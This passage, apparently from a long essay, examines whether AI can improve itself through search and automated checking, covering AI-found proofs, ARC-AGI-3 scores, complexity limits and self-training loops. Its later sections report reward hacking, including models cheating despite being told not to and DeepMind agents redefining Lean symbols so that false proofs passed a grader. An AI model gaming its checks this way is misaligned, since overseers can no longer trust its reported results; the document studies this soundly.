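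Less is public about how AI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP. For a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proof shows that no method can calculate the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions. Two companies releasing proofs on the same day suggests that AI had become capable enough to find one, and makes a single lucky run less likely. The previous month, an internal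 Claude model had found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic says it had no human input.

These results count as search only in the guided sense. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026). Even with only two options for each line, a program would face 2^76,000 combinations, far too many for brute-force search. The role of scaling is harder to assess because public accounts of the three proofs focus on the mathematics and include little about compute. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the success came from larger models, longer searches or better training.

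The more important uncertainty is whether the proofs contain new concepts. Benson-Tilsen had said that new concepts would be strong evidence of general intelligence if mathematicians found them interesting and built on them. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving one should take a new kind of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. In the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. The Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

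If that impression survives closer reading, it will count against the view that search can only recombine what people already know. But mathematicians had barely begun to read the proof, and Alpöge had supplied its starting point. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was working without AI on an unfinished 940-page proof, so the necessary ideas may have been easier to reach than the problem's reputation suggested.

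### Hunting for curves, and calculating in physics

In principle, the search for elliptic curves of high rank suits a machine better than the Riemann hypothesis does. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the others. Finding a curve of high rank is very hard, but checking one is routine once someone has the curve and enough solutions. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

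This is still quick progress, since the record had risen by only one in the previous 18 years. But nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, and the machines extended an existing human method. In this case, a perfect check and a lot of search did not produce a better idea of where to look.

Theoretical physics is a better test of how far the skill carries over, because proof checkers don't cover most of it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer, that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, for an average of under $3 each. Graders had marked several of its answers wrong before finding that the errors were in the human solutions.

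NVIDIA's olympiad system used roughly $4,000 of computing per problem, and $3 buys only a tiny fraction of that sampling. So whatever search went into this ability mostly took place during training. Still, someone had picked the calculations and made sure each was well defined, which can be the hardest part of real physics.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer directly by comparing more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. Huan and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. The model also improved at other kinds of task when it learned by reinforcement learning, but it often lost general abilities when it learned by imitating worked solutions.

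This result is encouraging for the search-and-train loop, which relies on reinforcement learning. It also helps explain why people who look at different models reach opposite conclusions about transfer. But the other tasks, such as scientific questions, coding and following instructions, could also be scored. The experiment shows that skill can transfer between subjects, but it gives little evidence about whether skill can transfer to work that nobody knows how to score.

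### Puzzles designed to resist brute force

ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet first published in 2019 while at Google, is perhaps the cleanest test of whether a system can learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers don't help.

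Brute force helped at first. Given 100 simple operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, a computer can try all 100 million chains of four and keep the ones that reproduce the examples. Trying every chain of eight would be hopeless, with 10¹⁶ possibilities. A program that enumerated combinations like this won the first public competition, in 2020, by solving 20 percent of the hidden puzzles. The organisers later found that 49 percent of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one of that year's entries, which suggested that many of the puzzles measured little about intelligence.

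Language models made the guessing much better. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle, kept those that fitted the examples, and solved 50 percent of a public set. That December, on a different set, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. Taking about 170 times as many samples fixed about half of the remaining failures.

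ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is much harder to brute-force. It consists of 135 small games with no instructions, and a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) explains the scoring. The reference for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time, and the score on a level is

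(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1 percent, so trying everything scores almost nothing. People could solve every game, while the best of the leading models scored 0.37 percent.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the benchmark, up from 0.43 percent for the previous model. Alberto Romero wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026) that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year, though this took only about two months.

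| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI got the higher figure in the last column by running the model with two general settings that keep earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. Chollet accepts such settings if every customer can use them and they weren't developed for the puzzles. Software written for particular games doesn't meet the second condition. With a hand-made program around it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the program's designers knew and 0 on one they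 didn't.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best evidence that the newest scores did not come from brute force. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. In the standard set-up, the whole test cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and $48,000 at the medium one, because more thinking before each move meant far fewer moves. The model may still have done a lot of search, since the scoring counts actions and not computation. But a system can search a game internally only after it has worked out the rules, and Chollet wanted to measure the ability to work them out.

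It is unclear how general the skill is. Newer models were trained after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and their developers may have trained them on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored below the older model on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness is one person's benchmark and did not cover GPT-6 Astra, so I would discount the ARC-AGI-3 gains only somewhat.

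Open systems have caught up on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition, which ran offline, solved 91.25 percent of the private puzzles, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier.

All this is good evidence that current models can learn new rules quickly. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, because a game always registers whether the player has finished the level.

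### A growing chasm?

AI can restructure a large body of code and still fumble an everyday question. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (2026) that this happens because reinforcement learning needs automatic feedback, so progress is fastest where a machine can verify the result. If he is right, the gap between AI's skill at checkable tasks and its skill at other tasks should widen.

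In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks, so in their view those tests miss what matters.

Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a major conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

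The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. The missing skill was therefore not simply telling good work from bad, since the AI reviewers could recognise a weak paper.

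Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, and that the reviewers, who had strong views on how to answer their own questions, knew an AI had written the work. When they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

METR independently found a similar pattern in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier tests. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America summarises the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

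These studies show a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) offers some evidence over time, using data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes in real work. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. This fits the idea of a growing gap, but the data also depend on which tasks employees hand over to AI, and they may be slow to hand over longer ones.

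The most serious reply is that AI may be able to improve itself even if its skill at checkable problems doesn't carry over to open-ended work. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If a new training method produces a model that scores higher for the same compute, people can tell that it worked without refined taste. METR's study of Anthropic provides some support for this, estimating that the company's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

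I think Yudkowsky is right about the many parts of AI development where a test takes little time and compute, such as making training code run faster. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could already do that sort of engineering. His argument is weaker where each test is a large training run, because a laboratory can do only a few of them and someone has to choose which ideas to test. That choice looks much more like the research judgement that the agents failed at.

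People who expect fast progress can also argue that the agents are out of date. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, but soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra nearly finished the test. Whatever made that possible could improve research judgement too. However, the improvement came on games with a definite score, and when METR tested publicly available models in November, it still found no useful evaluations among those the AI had designed.

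## Does the difficulty of search put a ceiling on self-improvement?

Even if a machine can check any answer perfectly, there may be far too many answers to check. Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives good reasons to believe that no method can solve every case of certain problems quickly. If improving an AI system were such a problem, self-improvement would stall even with perfect checks. In 2012 a computer scientist offered a theorem to that effect. Its logic is sound, but the task it rules out is much harder than what a self-improving AI would have to do.

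### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 100 things to try at each step. There are then 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible paths. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 300 trillion years. A model that narrows each step to two options leaves 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, which an ordinary computer can check.

The model can also narrow the search wrongly. If its two options include the right step 95 percent of the time, the search has a 36 percent chance of keeping every right step in a 20-step proof. For a 100-step proof, the chance is 0.6 percent.

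The table shows the longest proof, in steps, that a search could find by trying every path, given a trillion attempts or a thousand times as many.

| Options left at each step | 10¹² attempts | 10¹⁵ attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 39 | 49 |
| 1.5 (average) | 68 | 85 |
| 1.1 (average) | 289 | 362 |

A thousandfold increase in compute extends a blind search from six steps to seven, and a search with two options per step from 39 to 49. This is why Yudkowsky, in 2002, could expect exponentially more compute to bring only linear gains to a crude system. He was right about any search whose guidance stays the same. Better guidance lengthens the search without extra compute, and narrowing the options per step from 2 to 1.5 adds 29 steps. A search-and-train loop improves the guidance, so combinatorial explosion limits the loop only if there is a limit to how good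 the guidance can get.

A result from Anthropic related to the Riemann hypothesis gives a sense of how small a well-guided search can be. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which went much deeper, and it found a new lower bound. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, as much text as a few hundred books, which is tiny compared with the numbers in the table. We can't tell how much the extra depth mattered from one success with no comparison run, but 650 shallow attempts were clearly not enough.

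### The best possible search method, and why nobody uses it

In 1973 Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, described a single procedure that solves any problem with checkable answers almost as fast as the best program for that problem. It runs every possible program at once and divides the computer's time among them by length. A program that is L bits long gets a share of 1/2ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the share. Whenever a program produces a candidate answer, the procedure checks it, and it stops at the first one that passes. If the best program for the problem is L bits long and needs T steps, the whole search needs about

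2ᴸ × T

steps, plus the time spent on checking. Nobody has to know which program is best, or even that it exists.

The factor 2ᴸ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so complexity theorists would usually ignore it, but in practice it makes Levin's procedure far too slow. If a 100-bit program, about the length of 12 characters of text, could solve a problem in one second, Levin's procedure would need around 4 × 10²² years. In 2002 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter cut the factor to 5, but his method adds a one-time search through proofs that is itself astronomically long. The Gödel machine, a later design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help, faces the same difficulty.

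So by the usual measure of speed in complexity theory, Levin found an optimal search method half a century ago, and no self-improving AI will ever beat it by more than a constant factor. But that factor can be enormous. When Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle, half of the puzzles had a correct program among them. In Levin's ordering, a program of only 300 characters would come after more than 10⁷⁰⁰ others. Training on code written by people moved the correct program forward in the order by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

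### A theorem against the intelligence explosion

A problem is in the class P if some program can solve every case of it in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Arranging a school's timetable so that no teacher has two classes at once is in NP, since a finished timetable is quick to check. It is also NP-complete, meaning a polynomial-time method for every timetable would give one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, and therefore that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

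The philosopher Chalmers (2010) developed Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could set off a chain of ever better ones. The chain can begin only if people build the first machine by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces intelligence but isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to adjust it to get ever cleverer children. Training a neural network seems to be extendible, since people can use more compute or a better algorithm.

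Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, objected in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), published in the same journal as Chalmers's paper. He stated his result in a companion report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012): there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

The result depends on McDermott's definition, which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, describe in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Each round of improvement must yield a program that can solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in some NP-complete class, and that size must grow polynomially with the number of rounds. If such a method existed and each round took polynomial time, someone with a timetable of size n could run enough rounds to cover size n and then run the resulting program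 on the timetable. The whole job would take polynomial time for every timetable, so P would equal NP.

Muehlhauser and Salamon answered that an intelligence explosion needs machines that outperform people and keep improving, not an efficient method for solving NP-complete problems, which people don't have either. A machine could be far better than any person at designing AI and still be unable to solve some timetabling problems.

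They were right, and the history of AI since then supports them. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, on boards of any size, takes exponential time, a result that doesn't depend on open questions like P versus NP. By McDermott's standard, no method could extend a chess program's skill indefinitely. Yet AlphaZero went from random moves to beating a champion program in hours, because it only had to play well on the standard board, not perfectly on boards of every size. Training a neural network is also formally hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether some setting of the weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network with only three units. AI companies still train networks with billions of weights, because they need only a good setting, not a perfect one.

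The theorem does count against the strongest version of the claim, in which an AI improves itself until every checkable problem is easy. If P and NP differ, some of these problems will be hard for a superhuman AI, as they are for people. A more damaging objection to Chalmers concerns the size of each gain. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and other defenders of an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. Even if successive improvements are possible, they could become steadily harder to find. That depends on the returns to research, not on complexity classes.

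### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean only that the hardest problems take longer than polynomial time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger limit in 1999, based on the 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT gives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each with at most three variables, and asks whether some assignment of true or false to the variables meets every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

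Better algorithms have reduced the work needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT with n variables from about 2ⁿ steps to about 1.31ⁿ. Each extra variable then multiplies the work by 1.31 instead of 2, but a computer a thousand times faster can still handle only about 26 more variables in the same time. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce this factor below some number greater than 1. If this is true, it puts a ceiling on what a self-improving system could do on the hardest cases of 3-SAT and many related problems. The system could improve its algorithm up to a point, after which each thousandfold increase in compute would add only a fixed number of variables.

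On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O hides a constant. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large enough problems it beats any fixed factor. "Large enough" means very large. Even with the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, the formula gives no saving at all over trying every choice when n is 65,536. It halves the exponent when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

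The actual constants are much worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates the problem size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones. In the easier case, with as many conditions as variables, the original version is faster only beyond about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate fell from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). OpenAI's algorithm has an even larger crossover point, and both companies' papers say that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

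Majdoddin finished this work four days after the announcements, choosing the questions and directions and using Claude models to search the literature, develop the proofs and write the code. This is a small case of AI improving something AI had invented, and the improvement was huge by ordinary measures. But Majdoddin proved that algorithms built on the same plan, including Anthropic's and all of Majdoddin's versions, can't win on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical version would need a different idea.

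The theoretical ceiling has moved only slightly. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed a weaker limit, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. For 3-SAT, it amounts to saying that the exponent can't fall to n^0.99, or to n raised to any other fixed power less than 1, and the new algorithms don't reduce it that far. Brunner and colleagues prove that many of the limits researchers had derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold, in slightly weaker form, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. For example, if that hypothesis is true, colouring a network's n points with three colours so that no two linked points match still can't be done in 2^(n^0.99) steps. McDermott's theorem assumes even less, only that P and NP differ. That question remains open because the new running time still grows faster than every fixed power of n.

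The refutation matters mainly as evidence about how far to trust conjectured limits. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, but specialists were less sure of it. Impagliazzo said in 2012 that it had about an even chance of being true. In *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an AFP interview published in The Standard, Paturi said his first reaction was surprise, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, "felt vindicated". Williams thought the result could make computing much more efficient in many settings. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

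OpenAI had asked its model to refute only the strong version of the hypothesis, which is easier to refute because it claims more, but the model refuted both versions. Williams found some of the proof routine, but thought two or three parts looked alien. Anyone who argues that self-improvement must stop at some conjectured limit now has to allow for the chance that a machine will disprove the conjecture. That chance is much smaller for P ≠ NP, because far more people have tried to refute it and doing so would require a far larger improvement.

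### Blind search has produced general intelligence once

Evolution made human brains by varying genes at random and keeping whatever reproduced, with no model to propose promising changes and no target. So a blind search can reach general intelligence if it is large enough. The number of possible genomes is far larger than anything in the table above, but evolution didn't have to examine them all, because useful changes could build on earlier ones and every intermediate creature worked well enough to survive.

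In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to repeat evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems were alive at any time, and that their brains performed roughly 10⁴ operations a second on average, like a nematode worm's. Over the billion or so years since the first neurons, about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations.

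No existing computer could do that. A good AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so the calculation would use 10²⁹ joules, nearly a billion years of the world's current electricity production. Cotra treated the number of operations as close to an upper limit on what AI should need, and gave it only a 10 percent weight among several estimates. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the creatures' bodies and environments. But evolution was also wasteful, because it selected for resisting disease and finding mates as well as for thinking, and each result took a whole generation.

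The estimate also assumes that Earth's history was typical. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers exist only where evolution has produced intelligent life. They would therefore see a success in their own planet's history even if evolution succeeded on only one suitable planet in a billion. In that case, someone trying to repeat evolution's success should expect to run a billion Earth histories, or about 10⁵⁰ operations.

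The speed at which intelligence appeared on Earth is weaker evidence than it looks that intelligence is easy to evolve. If some step on the way to human intelligence takes 100 billion years on average, and planets stay habitable for only a few billion, then almost every planet fails. On the few that succeed, including ours, the step must have happened within a few billion years, while the planet was still habitable.

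Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that this effect can't distort. The ancestors of octopuses split from ours more than 500 million years ago, when the common ancestor had at most a simple nervous system, yet octopuses also evolved large brains and the ability to solve problems. Crows are another example, though they are more closely related to us. People would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses had become clever, so octopuses are a second case of evolved intelligence and suggest that evolution can get that far fairly easily. But no other lineage has produced language or science, so the selection effect could still hide a very unlikely step between clever animals and people.

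The strength of the objection also depends on what people can infer from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for theories with many observers, and so for the view that intelligence evolves easily. Some philosophers reject this assumption, and without it repeating evolution could take far more computation than Cotra estimated.

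AI companies are not trying to repeat evolution's search. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it starts with much of what evolution and human culture have already found. This avoids most of the 10⁴¹ operations, but it also means that the success of language models is not evidence that blind search works, and evolution's record is no guide to how far they will get once they need ideas that nobody has written down. People searching for better AI also have to write their own test of success, whereas evolution had a built-in one, which was whether an organism left descendants.

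## What happens when there is no reliable check?

A search-and-train loop learns to produce whatever its verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, training makes the model better at writing those wrong answers, and more search turns up more of them. Models that write and mark their own exercises usually improve for a few rounds, but many then level off or get worse. Researchers have found ways to strengthen the checks, but these methods work best in mathematics and programming, where the checks were already good.

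### A small error rate and a large search

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it accepts all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of what it accepts is right. Searching ten times as long gives 1,000 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones, which is the same proportion but ten times as many mistakes to sort out. On a harder problem, where one candidate in 100,000 is right, only about 0.1 percent of the accepted answers are right.

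For 90 percent of the accepted answers to be right in the first case, the verifier would have to let through no more than about one in 9,000 wrong answers. Adding an equally good verifier would achieve this if the two made unrelated mistakes, because only one wrong answer in 10,000 would get past both. But models of the same family tend to make the same mistakes. For example, NVIDIA's olympiad judges all gave full marks to the same refuted proof.

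Training makes this worse. The 1 percent is the error rate on wrong answers that the model wrote before training. In this example, training would reward ten wrong answers for every right one, so the model would learn to write the kind of wrong answer that passes, and the error rate would rise. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* describes five test games, each with a deliberate flaw in its scoring or rules. Models trained on them by reinforcement learning consistently learned to exploit the flaws.

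Telling a model not to cheat helps very little. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that a model hacked its reward 80 percent of the time with the original prompt, 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained an Anthropic Opus-class model on many real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and the effects spread beyond cheating on those tasks. The researchers say this could plausibly happen in a training run without serious effort to prevent reward hacking, and that the industry has no general solution. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed up an earlier Anthropic result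 of this kind in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and found some of the same effect outside a company's own training set-up.

### From proof checkers to a model's own opinion

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the checks that self-improving systems use. From strongest to weakest, they are proof checkers, running the program, models acting as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. The systems that improved most tended to use the stronger checks, although the researchers call this a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. The table separates test suites from benchmarks and adds real-world outcomes, which their ranking leaves out.

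| Verifier | What gets past it | What a check costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | A valid proof of the wrong statement | Little computing, but someone has to write the statement formally |
| Test suite | Errors that no test covers, and code written to fit the tests | Usually little, once the tests exist |
| Benchmark score | Gains that don't carry over to other tasks | From minutes to a whole training run |
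| Model as judge | Confident mistakes, especially ones that the judge would also make | Little, and it works on almost anything |
| Real-world outcome | Good or bad luck, and effects of other causes | Often months or years |

Even a proof checker can be exploited if the software around it is flawed. Google DeepMind had 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, work together on 71 mathematical problems in Lean. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the grading software filtered out certain keywords and confirmed that each proof compiled, but did not fully check that it proved the intended statement. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by changing what its symbols meant. The platform put accepted proofs into a shared library, where other agents found the trick. *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (The Next Web) reports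 that the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems this way.

Lean's logic worked correctly throughout, and a stricter grader could have rejected these proofs. Some agents noticed the false proofs, warned the others and suggested fixes, so a group of agents can find faults in a check as well as exploit them.

### Models that set their own exercises

A loop that needs people to write its problems will eventually run short of them, so several groups have had models write their own. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses small programming puzzles, each made of a program, an input and an output. The model sees part of a puzzle and has to work out the rest. For example, given a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the input 3, 1, 3, it should answer 1, 3. The check is reliable because a computer runs the program.

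The same model writes and solves the puzzles. It gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward the less often it solves the puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way gained an average of 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although it was trained only on programs. The overall gain was greater for larger models, at 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points with 14 billion.

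*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries the same idea without a computer to check the answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the Solver trains on it. The Challenger is rewarded most when about half of the Solver's answers agree with the most common one.

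Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how many of these voted answers were right. The scores are for a 4-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics benchmarks.

| Round | Voted answers that were right | Average mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 46.5 |

The design helps explain the decline. The Challenger looks for questions that divide the Solver's votes, where a majority vote is least reliable. The vote was still right more often than a single answer, but its lead shrank. On the first round's questions, the vote was right 79 percent of the time, and a single answer from the Solver trained in that round was right 59 percent of the time. By the third round, the figures were 63 and 50.5 percent. In VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Huang called the decline in label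 quality a fundamental problem for self-training systems.

Absolute Zero avoids this problem because it has a reliable check, but its models still lose variety. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found that Absolute Zero's models did better than their base models with a few tries per problem and slightly worse with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The trained models' outputs also became less varied. The study covered only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

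Other systems show that the outcome depends on the design:

- *Dr. Zero (2026)* trained models to search for information. They gained a lot in the early rounds and little or nothing afterwards.
- *MM-Zero (2026)* trained a model on images. Its average score rose from 50.7 percent to 54.1 after three rounds and 56.6 after five.
- *RemoteZero (2026)* trained a model on satellite images. Accuracy rose from 63.2 percent after the first round to 71.3 after the sixth, by which point it was levelling off. It resumed rising when the researchers kept adding new data.
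- *Easy Samples Are All You Need (2026)* started with a small share of problems with known answers. The accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds.

The last of these is the most direct counterexample to R-Zero and suggests that a little reliable outside information can keep a loop from drifting.

### Why closed loops degrade

Models can lose variety without making mistakes. If one in 1,000 of the current model's solutions uses an unusual method, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those solutions, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them uses the method. In that case, the next model will probably use it even less often, and after many rounds the method may disappear. Chen, Wang and Qu cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lost rare cases in this way.

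A model used as a judge can separate good answers from bad ones only up to its own ability. Once the model being trained reaches that level, it can raise its score further only by exploiting the judge's errors, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. A model that judges its own answers tends to reward the mistakes it is most confident about.

Repeated self-criticism shows a milder version of the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies revised their own work ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent. A single verification step in the third round led the models to make real changes again.

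These results support Chen, Wang and Qu's conclusion that a completely closed loop degrades. But companies can add new data, tests and human judgement to the loop whenever they want. Nobody has established how much outside information a loop needs, and that question matters far more to the argument about self-improvement than whether a completely closed loop would fail.

### Three conditions for learning in a closed system

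Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind set out what a closed loop would need before most of these experiments took place. In Schaul (2024), *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, an agent learns inside a system that receives nothing from outside, while an observer outside the system judges whether it is improving. The observer's judgement can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from a substitute, such as a score or a model acting as judge. Schaul argues that it can master any ability if three conditions hold:

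1. Feedback: the substitute tells the agent enough, and stays in line with what the observer wants.
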